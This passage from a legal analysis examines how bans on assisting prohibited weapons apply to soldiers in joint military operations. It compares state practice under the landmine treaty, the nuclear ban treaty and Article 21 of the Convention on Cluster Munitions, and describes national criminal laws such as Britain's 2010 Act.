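| Planning mine use | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, New Zealand | |
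| Agreeing to rules of engagement that permit it | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden | |
| Requesting it | Britain, Canada, Moldova, Netherlands | |
| Training others for it | Britain, Moldova, New Zealand | |
| Guarding or carrying mines | Britain, Yemen | Australia (guarding an ally's personnel), Germany (protecting allied storage and transport sites) |
| Knowingly benefiting from an ally's mines | Brazil, Britain, Mexico, Moldova, Portugal, Switzerland, Yemen | Australia and New Zealand (incidental benefit), Norway (cover from existing minefields) |

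Members agree most on planning and rules of engagement, where they can decline to sign something, and least on benefiting from mines, which a soldier often can't avoid. New Zealand said that a small country whose troops serve under other nations' commanders "would be unable to prevent" them from receiving the indirect cover of a minefield. Norway let its soldiers take over positions that already had mines around them, provided that they did not strengthen or renew the minefield. That seems the most workable of the rules on benefit, since it depends on what the soldier does.

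Another difficulty is that benefiting from an act is not the same as assisting it. If an ally lays a minefield without consulting anyone, troops who later shelter behind it have not helped to lay it. But if they tell the ally in advance that they will rely on the mines, they give it a reason to lay them. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Military Operations* (2004) suggested a narrower rule, against operations in which members "intentionally" derive a direct military benefit. By 2009 the organization's list referred to "knowingly" deriving any military benefit, which covers many more soldiers and has less support in the treaty text.

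Besides the eight members that limited the ban to "direct" or "active" help, the 2009 fact sheet counts 43 that would take no part in planning or carrying out mine use in joint operations. That was up from 32 in February 2004, but still well under a third of the membership. Not all 43 governments accepted the whole list. Belgium's statement, as quoted in the fact sheet, rules out only mine use by Belgian units themselves, and Hungary's is similar. The 43 also include Japan, although it had told Landmine Monitor's *Banning Antipersonnel Mines* (2003), the campaign's annual survey, that its constitution kept its forces out of joint operations altogether.

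Attempts to turn the list into an agreed rule failed. In May 2003 the ICRC's *Intervention of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2003) reported that contacts with some members had raised concerns that those members might not apply the ban strictly. It urged members to reach a common understanding by their review conference in 2004. In June 2003 the chairs of the relevant committee proposed wording. Japan objected that the wording amounted to new rules and would put off states that had yet to join. It argued that "a certain degree of abstraction" was indispensable in a treaty covering states in such different situations. Germany saw "no merit in defining behavior which it knows it cannot live up to", because its agreements with the allied forces on its soil required it to protect and maintain their storage and transport sites.

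The review conference ended without a formal understanding, as Human Rights Watch (2007) told a later meeting. Japan had a point about membership, but the vagueness also caused problems for the armies it was supposed to help. In *Taking the Next Step*, a US Army lawyer's guide to working with Australian, British and Canadian forces, Jacobs (2004) observes that the three countries implement the treaty differently, which makes cooperation harder. American planners have to know an officer's nationality to know what they may ask that officer to do.

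Human Rights Watch pressed for agreement again at the 2009 review conference, but members still have no common definition. Public statements of position have since become rare. The UN list contains only one later declaration on joint operations, which Poland made when it ratified in December 2012. It repeats the British formula and lost its purpose when Poland left the treaty in February 2026. Estonia, one of the 43, has also left.

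### Whether Afghanistan or Iraq tested the positions

Australia, Britain, Canada and France all had troops in Afghanistan by early 2002, serving alongside American forces that were still free to use mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Afghanistan* describes reports that US bombers dropped CBU-89 Gators, each of which scatters 22 anti-personnel and 72 anti-tank mines, on 10 October 2001, the third night of the American and British campaign. If the reports had been right, Britain would have been fighting beside an ally that was using mines.

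Later American accounts contradict them. The Congressional Research Service (2022) quotes a State Department official, Stanley Brown, saying that the United States last used anti-personnel mines in the 1991 Gulf War, apart from "one single incident of one munition" in Afghanistan in about 2002. Landmine Monitor's *United States* also records a single mine. It adds that American troops reportedly used Claymores in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. Claymores fire fragments in one direction, and the treaty allows them if a soldier detonates them by command.

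The more awkward case involved mines that nobody in the coalition had laid. Landmine Monitor reported in 2003 that American forces had incorporated Soviet-era minefields into their perimeter defences. The mines would have helped protect a soldier from a member state posted there. Norway's rule would have allowed him to stay but not to add mines. Under Australia's definition, the Americans were not "using" the mines because they had not laid them, so he had no prohibited act to assist. Brazil might well have disagreed, because it looked at the military benefit.

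Britain had already faced the same ambiguity in the Balkans. In May 2000 the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that over three years British forces had taken part in 15 joint operations "involving the use of anti-personnel landmines". In October a minister, John Spellar, explained that the mines were left over from earlier fighting and that neither Britain nor its partners had laid them during the operations.

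According to Landmine Monitor, Saddam Hussein's forces laid large numbers of mines in Iraq in 2003 and the coalition used none. The guidelines the United States had set in advance for its special forces working with British and Australian ones were therefore never needed for an American minefield. During the same war, coalition members could issue a "red card" against a strike they considered unlawful for them, even if another country was to carry it out and they were only supporting it. Michael Kelly, a former Australian military lawyer cited by Corsi and Rogers, recalled that the United States generally accepted these refusals. NATO had similarly let members decline to carry out or support bombing tasks over Kosovo in 1999.

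Corsi and Rogers take this history as proof that an assistance ban is compatible with joint operations. It shows that members can serve for years beside an ally that keeps mines, but it is weak evidence about serving beside one that lays them, because the Americans hardly laid any. Refusing to plan for mine use caused the allies little difficulty when the United States wasn't asking them to. US military lawyers had expected the ban to affect refuelling, transport and mission planning, all of which a large mining operation would have involved.

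Harder cases arose outside NATO and drew less attention. Russian troops stationed in Tajikistan, a treaty member, were mining its border with Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's 2002 fact sheet also raised the cases of Namibia, which fought alongside Angola against the UNITA rebels, and of Uganda, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, whose partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo may have been using mines. By 2003 Tajikistan had answered that its soldiers would refuse Russian orders to lay mines and that the two armies had separate chains of command. This was a reasonable answer about orders, but it did not explain how the ban applied to a government when an ally was laying mines on its territory.

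### The nuclear ban treaty and alliances

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted by 122 states in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, bans assistance in the same words as the landmine treaty, including "in any way". It also has no clause on joint operations, partly because almost all of the American allies that had pressed for one in the cluster munitions negotiations boycotted the nuclear ones. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. No NATO member or nuclear-armed state has joined.

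The ban on assistance is more demanding for alliances under the nuclear treaty than under the landmine treaty because of the main acts it covers. Parties to the nuclear treaty may not possess nuclear weapons, use them or threaten to use them. A nuclear alliance depends every day, even in peacetime, on some members possessing the weapons and being ready to fire them. With landmines, the question of assistance mostly comes up when an ally is about to lay some. The landmine treaty also bans stockpiling, but no alliance has asked its members to declare that mines are essential to their security.

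Most NATO governments have treated the nuclear ban treaty as incompatible with NATO membership. In October 2016, before the UN voted to open negotiations, the United States sent its allies a paper warning that a ban could obstruct nuclear planning and training, and urged them to vote against the talks rather than abstain. The Dutch government cited its NATO obligations as one reason for its 2017 vote on the treaty.

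The Harvard clinic where Corsi and Rogers wrote their memorandum argued the opposite in *Nuclear Umbrella Arrangements and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018). It said a state may join the treaty and stay in the alliance if it gives up the nuclear "umbrella", an ally's promise to defend it with nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, the charity that publishes the annual *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, also holds that the treaty permits a member to be in an alliance with nuclear-armed states if it doesn't help with or encourage the prohibited acts.

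Who is right depends on what NATO obliges its members to do. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits its members to mutual defence and does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear commitment appears in policy documents, above all the Strategic Concept, which since 2010 has stated that NATO will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. These documents do not bind states as a treaty does, and allies have dissented before. In the 1980s Denmark used footnotes to NATO communiqués to reject parts of the alliance's nuclear policy. The clinic therefore seems to have the better legal argument. Article 18 of the ban treaty preserves members' duties under existing agreements only where those duties are consistent with the ban, and mutual defence by conventional means is.

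The political consequences could still be serious. The United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand refused to admit nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Switzerland belongs to no alliance, but a government working group advised in 2018 against joining the nuclear ban treaty, partly because Switzerland might want the protection of another state's nuclear weapons if it were attacked.

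Some states with nuclear-armed allies have joined the nuclear ban. The Philippines has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan has one with Russia. Their membership counts against the claim that any such alliance is incompatible with the ban. It is weaker evidence about NATO, because NATO's non-nuclear members sit on a committee for nuclear policy and jointly endorse the alliance's doctrine.

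Critics of the nuclear umbrella say that this endorsement is encouragement, because a government that signs a statement calling nuclear weapons the supreme guarantee of its security is telling nuclear-armed states to keep them. The best reply is that if encouragement must have some effect on the main act, a single signature from Luxembourg probably doesn't qualify, since the United States would keep its arsenal without it. But Washington cites reassuring its allies as one reason for its nuclear posture, so their collective support may well have an effect. A state that wanted to comply could avoid the problem by dissociating itself from the nuclear passages, as Denmark once did.

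It is less certain whether members of the nuclear ban treaty may take part in planning. All NATO members except France belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers discuss nuclear policy. Practice under the landmine ban suggests that a member could attend alliance meetings but not help plan nuclear use. During the negotiations, some delegations asked for a separate ban on planning or preparing to use nuclear weapons. The final text has none, although the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly bans "military preparations". A government could cite the omission to defend its seat on the group, but it would still have to explain why helping an ally choose targets was not assistance "in any way" with a threat to strike them.

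Exercises such as Steadfast Noon, in which NATO practises nuclear missions each autumn, raise a similar problem. Non-nuclear allies contribute conventional aircraft that would escort or support the bombers. By the standards of Britain's landmine list, this looks like training others and providing security for the weapon. But no one uses a nuclear weapon in an exercise, so the help is banned only if it contributes to possessing the weapons or threatening to use them. The International Court of Justice declined in 1996 to rule on the policy of deterrence, and it remains disputed whether a standing readiness to retaliate is a "threat" in law. If it is, an air force that rehearses the escort helps make the threat credible.

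The *Ban Monitor* judges that NATO's non-nuclear members are acting contrary to the nuclear ban treaty's prohibition on assistance and encouragement, although they are not breaking a commitment because they have not joined the treaty. Among states that have joined, it has questioned Kazakhstan's conduct because Russia tests missiles at the Sary-Shagan range there. The concern is that the range may be helping Russia develop weapons that Kazakhstan has promised never to help anyone develop, rather than that the two countries are allies.

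## Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention and its two readings

Members of the landmine treaty each set their own terms for joint operations, in declarations and military orders. The governments negotiating the cluster munitions ban in 2008 addressed the subject in the treaty itself. Article 21 lets members fight beside states outside the treaty, but members still disagree about whether it also lets them help those states use cluster munitions. Under the exception reading, Article 21 lifts the ban on assistance in joint operations, except for a short list of acts that stay forbidden. Under the no-exception reading, members may take part in joint operations, but the ban on assistance applies to everything they do there.

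### How the clause came about

Norway initiated the negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, in late 2006. At the February 2008 meeting in Wellington, twelve governments circulated a discussion paper on what the draft treaty would mean for international operations. Human Rights Watch names them as Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The concern extended beyond American allies, since Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were not among them.

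Governments that wanted a clause on joint operations argued that cluster munitions differed from landmines because states outside the treaty were more likely to use them. They had a point, since the United States had hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, while NATO had dropped cluster munitions on the Serbian city of Niš in April 1999. These governments also feared that their troops would be unfairly prosecuted for helping by accident. Many other states, along with the campaigners of the Cluster Munition Coalition, wanted only a ban on assistance, as in the earlier treaties. Any state worried about its alliances could then issue a national declaration, as Canada and Britain had done for landmines.

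The United States stayed out of the negotiations but tried to influence them. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) refers to more than 400 leaked State Department cables, which show that Washington repeatedly tried to sway allies and other governments on the draft, particularly on joint operations and American stockpiles abroad. The lobbying continued after the text was final. A 2011 fact sheet from the coalition's Monitor quotes a December 2008 message to Afghanistan, in which the State Department interpreted the phrase "military cooperation and operations" in Article 21 as covering all preparations for future operations, as well as moving cluster munitions through a member's territory and storing and using them there. Because the United States is not a party, its view does not count as practice under the Vienna Convention.

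Negotiators added Article 21 in the last stage of the Dublin conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross's September 2012 position paper, *Interoperability and National Legislation*, says that a limited number of states considered the clause critical to their support for the convention and eventual ratification. The article also made a concession to the other side by obliging members to campaign for the treaty among their allies, which no earlier weapons treaty with an assistance ban had required. The Cluster Munition Coalition still objected strongly, calling the clause politically motivated and complaining that it left the assistance ban unclear.

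Governments accepted the text with incompatible ideas of what it meant. When the conference adopted it, Iceland said that the permission for joint operations did not entitle members to avoid their specific obligations, and Norway said that the article "does not create loopholes". Canada said in 2011 that it had agreed to the text on the understanding that Article 21 lists in full what members may not do in joint operations. But Earl Turcotte, the diplomat who had led Canada's negotiating team, resigned that year over his government's interpretation. He thought the law the government was drafting would essentially allow Canada to "aid and abet" the use of cluster bombs.

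### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires members to encourage other states to join, with the goal of bringing in every state.

Paragraph 2 imposes three duties towards non-members. A member must notify their governments of its obligations under the convention, promote the convention's norms, and make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The last duty covers only use, so this paragraph does not require members to discourage them from making or storing the weapons.

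Human Rights Watch reads these duties broadly. It says a member in a joint operation should notify its ally at both the military and political levels, and again whenever the partners draft rules of engagement or plan a new operation. In its view, a member must also find out whether the ally intends to use cluster munitions and discourage their use at every stage, if necessary by withholding help. A duty to investigate is hard to derive from the word "discourage", but a government that deliberately avoided learning of a planned strike could hardly claim to have made its best efforts to prevent it.

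Paragraph 3 allows members and their military personnel to engage in military cooperation and operations with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". This permission applies "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" and "in accordance with international law".

Paragraph 4 then says that nothing in paragraph 3 authorises a member to do any of the following:

- develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions
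- "itself" stockpile or transfer them
- "itself" use them
- "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control"

The verbs "assist", "encourage" and "induce" do not appear in this list. The whole dispute is about what their absence means.

### The argument for an exception

Lawyers normally use "notwithstanding" to mean that one provision prevails over another, and the convention uses the word that way elsewhere. The Diplomatic Conference's *draft Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), dated two days before the final text, uses the phrase "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" in Article 3 to let states keep cluster munitions for training and transfer them for destruction. Without the phrase, Article 1 would forbid both. It seems natural to read it the same way in Article 21. Dutch ministers did so in March 2010, when they told their parliament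 that paragraph 3 is an exception to Article 1 and prevails over it, within the limits in paragraph 4.

If paragraph 3 permits only the "mere participation" that many landmine treaty members already considered lawful, it has almost no effect of its own, and the twelve governments at Wellington gained almost nothing.

Paragraph 4 supports this side more than anything in paragraph 3 does. Its statement that paragraph 3 does not authorise certain acts would be unnecessary if paragraph 3 authorised nothing that Article 1 forbids. Its list of those acts repeats most of Article 1 but omits the ban on assistance. The word "itself" suggests that the omission was deliberate, because it distinguishes a member that uses or stockpiles cluster munitions from one whose ally does.

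The item on requests is even harder to explain without the exception reading. Asking an ally to fire cluster munitions encourages their use, yet paragraph 4 forbids only an express request, and only when the member alone controls the choice of munition. If Article 1 still banned all encouragement, the drafters would have had little reason to ban a small part of it again under two conditions. On the exception reading, those conditions mark the limits of the permission.

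Governments also cite the legal risk to their soldiers. An officer in a coalition headquarters does not decide which weapons an ally uses, and she may find out only when she sees the strike plan. A short, complete list of forbidden acts would let her do her job without first working out how closely each task contributes to an ally's use of cluster munitions. This is a reason to want a clear rule, but national criminal law can protect her without freeing the state from its duty. The current disagreement is also not about accidental help, the danger these governments stressed in 2008.

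### The argument against one

Paragraph 3 permits "military cooperation and operations" but, as Human Rights Watch points out, contains no permission for members to assist with the use, production, transfer or stockpiling of cluster munitions while they cooperate. On this view, "notwithstanding" overrides Article 1 only where Article 1 might have stopped members from joining the operation at all. The comparison with Article 3 can also support this reading, because there the drafters named the otherwise forbidden acts they were permitting.

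Paragraph 3 would still have a purpose, because it rules out for cluster munitions the argument Brazil had made about landmines, that joint operations are unlawful if an ally might use the weapon. The word "might" fits this purpose, because it describes a risk about what the ally will do. The Red Cross paper similarly says that cooperation may continue despite the risk that members will be associated with an ally's cluster munitions. But the officer who has read the strike plan knows that the ally plans to use them, which is more than a risk.

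Human Rights Watch also appeals to the convention's purpose of ending the suffering from cluster munitions. It argues that if paragraph 4 is a complete list, a member could help to plan a cluster attack, identify the targets, drive the munitions to the front and guard them on arrival, all without breaking the treaty. But purpose alone can't settle the question, because treaties often make exceptions that limit their own aims. The governments that wanted Article 21 would say that a ban with more members serves the purpose better than a stricter one that they could not have joined.

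The conflict with paragraph 2 is a more serious problem for the exception reading. If paragraph 3 lifts the ban on assistance, it also lifts the bans on encouraging and inducing, because all three are in the same clause. The officer's country would then have to make its best efforts to discourage the ally from using cluster munitions, but could still recommend them as long as it did not expressly request their use in the narrow case that paragraph 4 describes. Human Rights Watch says that a single article cannot logically require a country to discourage the use of these weapons and also allow it to recommend them.

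Supporters of the exception could answer that paragraph 3 overrides Article 1 but not paragraph 2, so recommending cluster munitions would still be a breach. That removes the contradiction, but it also casts doubt on much of the help that the exception was meant to allow, because a country that supplies the coordinates for a cluster strike is not making its best efforts to discourage the strike either.

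The no-exception side treats paragraph 4 as a list of examples. It argues that the drafters named the gravest acts to prevent misunderstanding and left the rest to Article 1. That is plausible for producing, stockpiling and using the weapons, but much less so for requesting their use. A drafter who wanted an example of forbidden encouragement would hardly have chosen one so qualified that it seems to allow ordinary requests.

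Human Rights Watch also argues that the words "in accordance with international law" bring in the rules on interpreting treaties. Those rules apply anyway and don't decide between the two readings, so the argument adds little. The words may be more useful for showing that general international law still applies. Even if paragraph 3 lifts the convention's own ban on assistance, it doesn't permit a member to help with an indiscriminate strike.

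### Ireland, the Red Cross and a question in the Lords

Ireland presided over the Dublin negotiations, and its statement of March 2009 suggests a middle position between the two readings. It accepts that Article 21 permits a category of activity in joint operations, but says the list in paragraph 4 is not the only limit on that activity. The duty in paragraph 2 to discourage use is a second limit, and it rules out deliberate assistance. The obligation to perform treaties in good faith is a third, and it prevents a member from arranging for a non-member to do what the member may not do itself.

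Ireland expected the problem to arise mainly in peacekeeping. It promised to negotiate rules of engagement that left "no prospect" of cluster munitions being used on such missions. It also promised to order its troops never to assist deliberately, with violations punishable under military law. Its criminal statute is more lenient than these promises.

This seems the best account of how the article applies to the use of cluster munitions. It gives "notwithstanding" some effect, because a soldier whose routine work turns out to have contributed to a cluster strike does not put her country in breach. It also gives weight to paragraph 2. Its weakness is that paragraph 2 concerns only use, so the account offers less guidance on helping an ally store or transport cluster munitions that nobody is about to fire.

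The Red Cross also insists on reading the four paragraphs together. Its 2012 paper lists five kinds of conduct that it considers inconsistent with the convention's purpose and with the duty to discourage use:

- transporting cluster munitions
- specifically requesting others to use them
- ordering their use, "as opposed to passing an order in a chain of command"
- allowing others to stockpile them on territory under the member's jurisdiction or control
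- training others to use them

The ICRC says that the list is incomplete and that it has no in-depth knowledge of how multinational operations make decisions. The item on requests drops the "exclusive control" condition, so it forbids more than paragraph 4 does. The distinction between giving an order and passing one on favours staff officers who relay orders but may have no say in the decision. Causation does not explain this distinction, because an order must be relayed to reach the launcher.

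Britain holds the exception reading. On 9 June 2025, Lord Godson put the Human Rights Watch and Harvard argument to a minister in the House of Lords and asked whether it could support a successful legal challenge to the armed forces. According to Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025), the minister replied that he was satisfied it could not. He said that British law clearly set out the rules on joint operations, and that British forces had operated effectively with all their allies since 2010, "including in combat". Lord Browne read out paragraph 3, calling it a much simpler response.

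Neither answer rebuts the argument. A British statute doesn't determine what the convention requires of Britain. The alliance has kept operating effectively, but that doesn't show that British forces knowingly helped with a cluster munition strike, or that other members would have accepted it if they had. Citing paragraph 3 doesn't settle the dispute either, because the dispute is about what that paragraph means.

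Another peer asked whether Britain had formally made representations to its closest allies, as Article 21 obliges it to. The minister replied, "Absolutely; we are committed to it," but gave no example and went on to speak about mine clearance in Angola. He later added that Britain discourages all states, including those outside the convention, from acquiring and using cluster munitions.

### Six acts in the coalition headquarters

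The officer's own case shows most clearly how the readings differ in practice. Suppose she knows the ally will use cluster rockets against the enemy gun battery, and that the strike is otherwise lawful. The table gives the result for six acts that she or her compatriots might carry out. The last column shows whether each act is on the Red Cross list.

| Act | Exception reading | No-exception reading | Red Cross list, 2012 |
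|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to plan the cluster strike | Allowed | Banned | Not listed |
| Sending the ally the battery's coordinates for the strike | Allowed | Banned | Not listed |
| Refuelling the lorries that carry the rockets | Allowed | Banned | Not listed, though carrying the rockets is |
| Guarding the ally's rocket store | Allowed | Banned | Not listed, though hosting a stockpile is |
| Asking for cluster rockets by name | Allowed, unless her country alone controls the choice of munition | Banned | Listed |
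| Ordering the ally's crew to fire them | Banned if the choice of munition is hers alone; otherwise unclear | Banned | Listed, but not passing on someone else's order |

Governments have publicly given answers like those in the exception column. The Australian defence department said that under the country's draft law, its personnel could do what the first three rows describe: help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, provide intelligence for it and support it with logistics. When the British parliament was debating its own legislation, the government said that troops "could facilitate operations" in which a partner might use the weapons.

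Knowledge matters a great deal in the first three rows. Most supporters of the no-exception reading would not object if the officer contributed to the general plan for an offensive, or sent coordinates to a shared network from which any ally may choose targets. The Cluster Munition Coalition says that treaty members must not "intentionally or deliberately" assist. So the two sides largely agree about unintended assistance and about taking part in the operation as such. They disagree about whether an officer may help after reading the plan and learning that cluster munitions will be used.

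Guarding is different because the convention bans stockpiling as well as use. On the no-exception reading, a platoon that guards the ally's rockets is assisting with a prohibited activity even if the ally never fires one. On the exception reading, the platoon is allowed to do this because its country does not "itself" stockpile the rockets.

The scope of the ban on requests depends on what "exclusive control" means. The ally owns the rockets, its crew fires them and its commanders can refuse, so a member's officer will almost never have exclusive control over the choice. The clearest exception would be an officer the coalition has put in command of the ally's launchers, with full authority over what they fire. Anyone else could ask for cluster rockets by name. Read this way, the ban forbids very little, which is awkward for a provision that is supposed to be one of only four limits.

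An order from an officer with that authority breaks the treaty under either reading. It is either an express request made when she has exclusive control over the choice of munitions, or her own country's use of the weapon. But if the ally has kept a veto over its munitions, her order is closer to a request, and a supporter of the exception reading could defend it.

The exception reading also means that some soldiers must follow different rules for mines and cluster munitions. A British officer following her country's policies on both weapons would have to leave the room when the coalition discussed a minefield but could stay when it discussed cluster rockets. Defenders of this reading can fairly reply that the landmine treaty has no equivalent of Article 21. Human Rights Watch argues instead that the two treaties' nearly identical assistance bans should receive the same broad reading, and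 notes that 34 of the 43 landmine treaty members that had ruled out helping with mine use also signed the cluster munitions convention.

### Which states hold which view

At least 38 members and signatories agree that Article 21 does not let states avoid the assistance ban, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's 2025 count. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom take the opposite view. France, the Netherlands and Spain have said that Article 21 permits military cooperation, without saying which forms of assistance it allows.

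The 38 states that hold the no-exception reading include twelve NATO members, among them Germany, Norway and Sweden, which weakens any claim that an American ally cannot adopt it. The states that sponsored the Wellington paper are also divided. Australia, Britain and Canada hold the exception reading, while the Czech Republic, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland are among the 38. Finland, another sponsor, never joined the convention.

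The 38 are still a minority of the convention's members, which numbered 111 at the time, and one of them, the Democratic Republic of Congo, has only signed. More than 60 members are in none of these groups. The coalition says that more than three dozen have never expressed a view on joint operations, foreign stockpiles and transit, or investment, and it recorded no new statements on these issues in the year before its 2025 report. Most of the silent states, such as Nauru, San Marino and Sierra Leone, rarely have to think about coalition targeting, but their silence doesn't mean they agree about what the treaty means.

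The count also makes the 38 states look more united than they are. In 2011 the coalition's Monitor counted 17 states as holding this view and listed eight others separately, calling their views more ambiguous. Six of those eight are now among the 38: Belgium, Montenegro, New Zealand, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. Some may have made clearer statements since, but in 2011 the Monitor's evidence for Portugal was a promise not to use cluster munitions itself, whoever commanded the force. Montenegro had said that taking part in planning or carrying out joint operations was not "by itself" assistance, a formula used earlier for the landmine treaty.

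Bulgaria told Human Rights Watch that the list in paragraph 4 is exhaustive, which is a central claim of the exception reading, but it also said that joint operations do not authorise members to do what the convention prohibits. The 2025 count includes Bulgaria among the 38.

On the other side, the Dutch ministers who called paragraph 3 an exception also said it "does not free a state party" from the core of the treaty. They promised to urge allies not to use cluster munitions and, where a coalition's rules of engagement permitted them, to attach national reservations, or "caveats". Parliament could inspect the caveats in confidence. A Dutch officer might therefore have to follow stricter orders than her government thinks the convention requires. Japan has been reluctant to discuss its view in public. The 2011 fact sheet's evidence for that view is a leaked American cable from June 2008,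 in which a senior Japanese official reportedly said the convention would let Japan continue operations with the United States that involved American cluster munitions.

Few states openly support the exception reading, and those that do have much to gain from it. The no-exception reading has far more support, mostly from states that seldom face the problem, but also from enough American allies that it can't be dismissed as a position for countries without armies to deploy. The count doesn't resolve the legal question.

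### Condemning new use

The dispute over Article 21 spread to the wording of political declarations. During discussions linked to the Second Review Conference, which adopted its action plan in September 2021, members considered whether to condemn new use of cluster munitions without qualification. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, the four states that read Article 21 as an exception, joined by Lithuania, cited the article and argued forcefully against an unqualified condemnation.

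Their reasoning was presumably that the convention allows members to cooperate with states that may use cluster munitions, and requires them only to "discourage" such use. A blanket condemnation would then commit members to denouncing their own allies, perhaps in the middle of a joint operation. This is a weak legal argument. Nothing in paragraph 3 stops a member from criticising a partner, and a public statement is one of the easiest ways to meet the duty in paragraph 2. Governments may have good diplomatic reasons to avoid embarrassing an ally, but paragraph 2 makes no exception for them. The argument had also moved a long way since 2008. The allies had originally asked for protection for soldiers who helped by accident, and were now using the same clause to limit what members would say.

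The issue came up again at the Third Review Conference, held in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026. The presidency's draft declaration of 17 July, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), condemned use "by any actor, under any circumstances". It recalled the assistance ban in Article 1 but did not mention Article 21. A government that reads Article 21 as an exception could take the condemnation's opening words, "Guided by the object and provisions of the Convention", to include that article. The draft also expressed deep regret at Lithuania's withdrawal.

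CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war, confirms in *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) that governments adopted the Vientiane Capital Action Plan for 2027 to 2032 at the conference. The evidence about the condemnation is less direct. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) reports that Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine action agency, said ten days after the conference that it had strongly condemned any use by any party under any circumstances. Cambodia had an interest in stressing this, because Thai forces had used cluster munitions on its territory in 2025. Still, his account closely follows the draft, so the unqualified wording probably survived.

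If it did, the states that resisted such language before the Lausanne plan either gave way or accepted it with their own interpretation. The second is quite possible. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' official conference page, *Third Review Conference* (2026), has a heading for "Interpretative Declarations" among its documents, which suggests that at least one government wanted its understanding on the record. A condemnation of use would not settle the meaning of Article 21, since Britain could condemn every cluster strike and still maintain that its officers may help an ally carry one out.

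### Whether anyone has tested the clause

Under Article 8 of the convention, a member that questions whether another is complying may send it a "Request for Clarification" through the UN secretary-general, with supporting information. The other member has 28 days to answer. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, the first member may take the matter to the next Meeting of States Parties, the members' regular conference. The meeting decides whether to consider the matter further and may suggest ways to resolve it, but Article 8 gives it no power to send inspectors or impose penalties.

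Article 10 requires members that disagree about what the convention means to seek to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They may refer it to the International Court of Justice, but the court can hear it only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The convention, like the landmine treaty, forbids reservations, so members that hold the exception reading must defend it as an interpretation of the text.

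No member appears to have used either procedure over help given in a joint operation. The campaigners have not treated the disagreement as a compliance case either. Mary Wareham, delivering the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions* to the members' 2024 meeting, welcomed a dedicated agenda item on interpretation and said open discussion would help avoid "possible compliance issues in the future".

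It is easy to see why nobody has gone further. If an officer passed on target data for a cluster munition strike, the state best placed to know would be one of her country's partners in the operation, and it would have to rely on secret information to accuse an ally. A state outside the coalition would have little evidence to put in its request. Such cases may also be rare. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports allegations of recent use by several non-members, "possibly" including the United States, but these are unconfirmed. If it were confirmed that the United States had used cluster munitions in an operation with members taking part, those members would have to explain what their staff had done.

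The closest thing to a current case concerns Mali, a member and one of the 38 states that reject an exception. Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) says it was not possible to confirm who used them. Mine Action Review thinks Africa Corps, the Russian force supporting Mali's army, may have supplied them. If Malian troops fired the weapons, Mali broke the core prohibitions of Article 1 under any reading of Article 21.

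Mine Action Review argues that Mali would still be in breach if the Russians fired them, because Mali is responsible for the acts of foreign military actors that it contracts. The strike would then count as Mali's own use. But if a tribunal decided that the force was acting for Russia, a non-member, this would be a joint operation of the kind Article 21 describes. On the exception reading, Mali could then have guarded the munitions and identified the targets without violating the convention. The governments that pressed for the clause in 2008 were thinking of the United States, but its wording protects members that operate with any non-member state.

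The draft Vientiane declaration called for investigations into alleged use in Africa and elsewhere, and asked the parties concerned to report the results to all members. Mine Action Review wants Mali to conduct an independent inquiry and publish the findings. Neither is a request under Article 8. As long as nobody establishes who fired the weapons, Mali does not have to say what it thinks Article 21 allows.

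## National criminal laws for soldiers serving with allies

The Convention on Cluster Munitions binds states, so it relies on national courts to punish individuals. Article 9 requires each member to impose criminal penalties on people under its jurisdiction or control who do what the convention prohibits. The parliament of a member with troops in coalitions could either copy the assistance ban into its criminal law and let judges work out what Article 21 means, or specify in the law what its soldiers may do.

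Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway all made it a crime to help someone use cluster munitions. The maximum prison sentence is 14 years in Britain, ten in Australia, seven in New Zealand, five in Canada and two in Norway. All of these laws except Norway's also have a clause on joint operations, and the clauses differ widely.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* starts from a very broad offence, under which someone who assists the use of a cluster munition can be guilty without wanting anyone to use it. She has a defence if she did not know or suspect, and had no reason to suspect, that the conduct she was helping with might relate to such a weapon. A tanker driver who had heard rumours that an ally's cargo included cluster munitions would not have this defence.

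Section 9 would rescue the driver. The government's explanatory notes to the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act* (2010) call it the "interoperability defence" and describe it as giving effect to Article 21(3) of the convention. It covers acts done in the course of a military operation, or for its purposes, if the operation meets these conditions:

- British forces take part alongside those of at least one other state.
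- At least one of the other states is outside the convention.
- The operation involves, or might involve, conduct by that state's forces that the convention prohibits to members.

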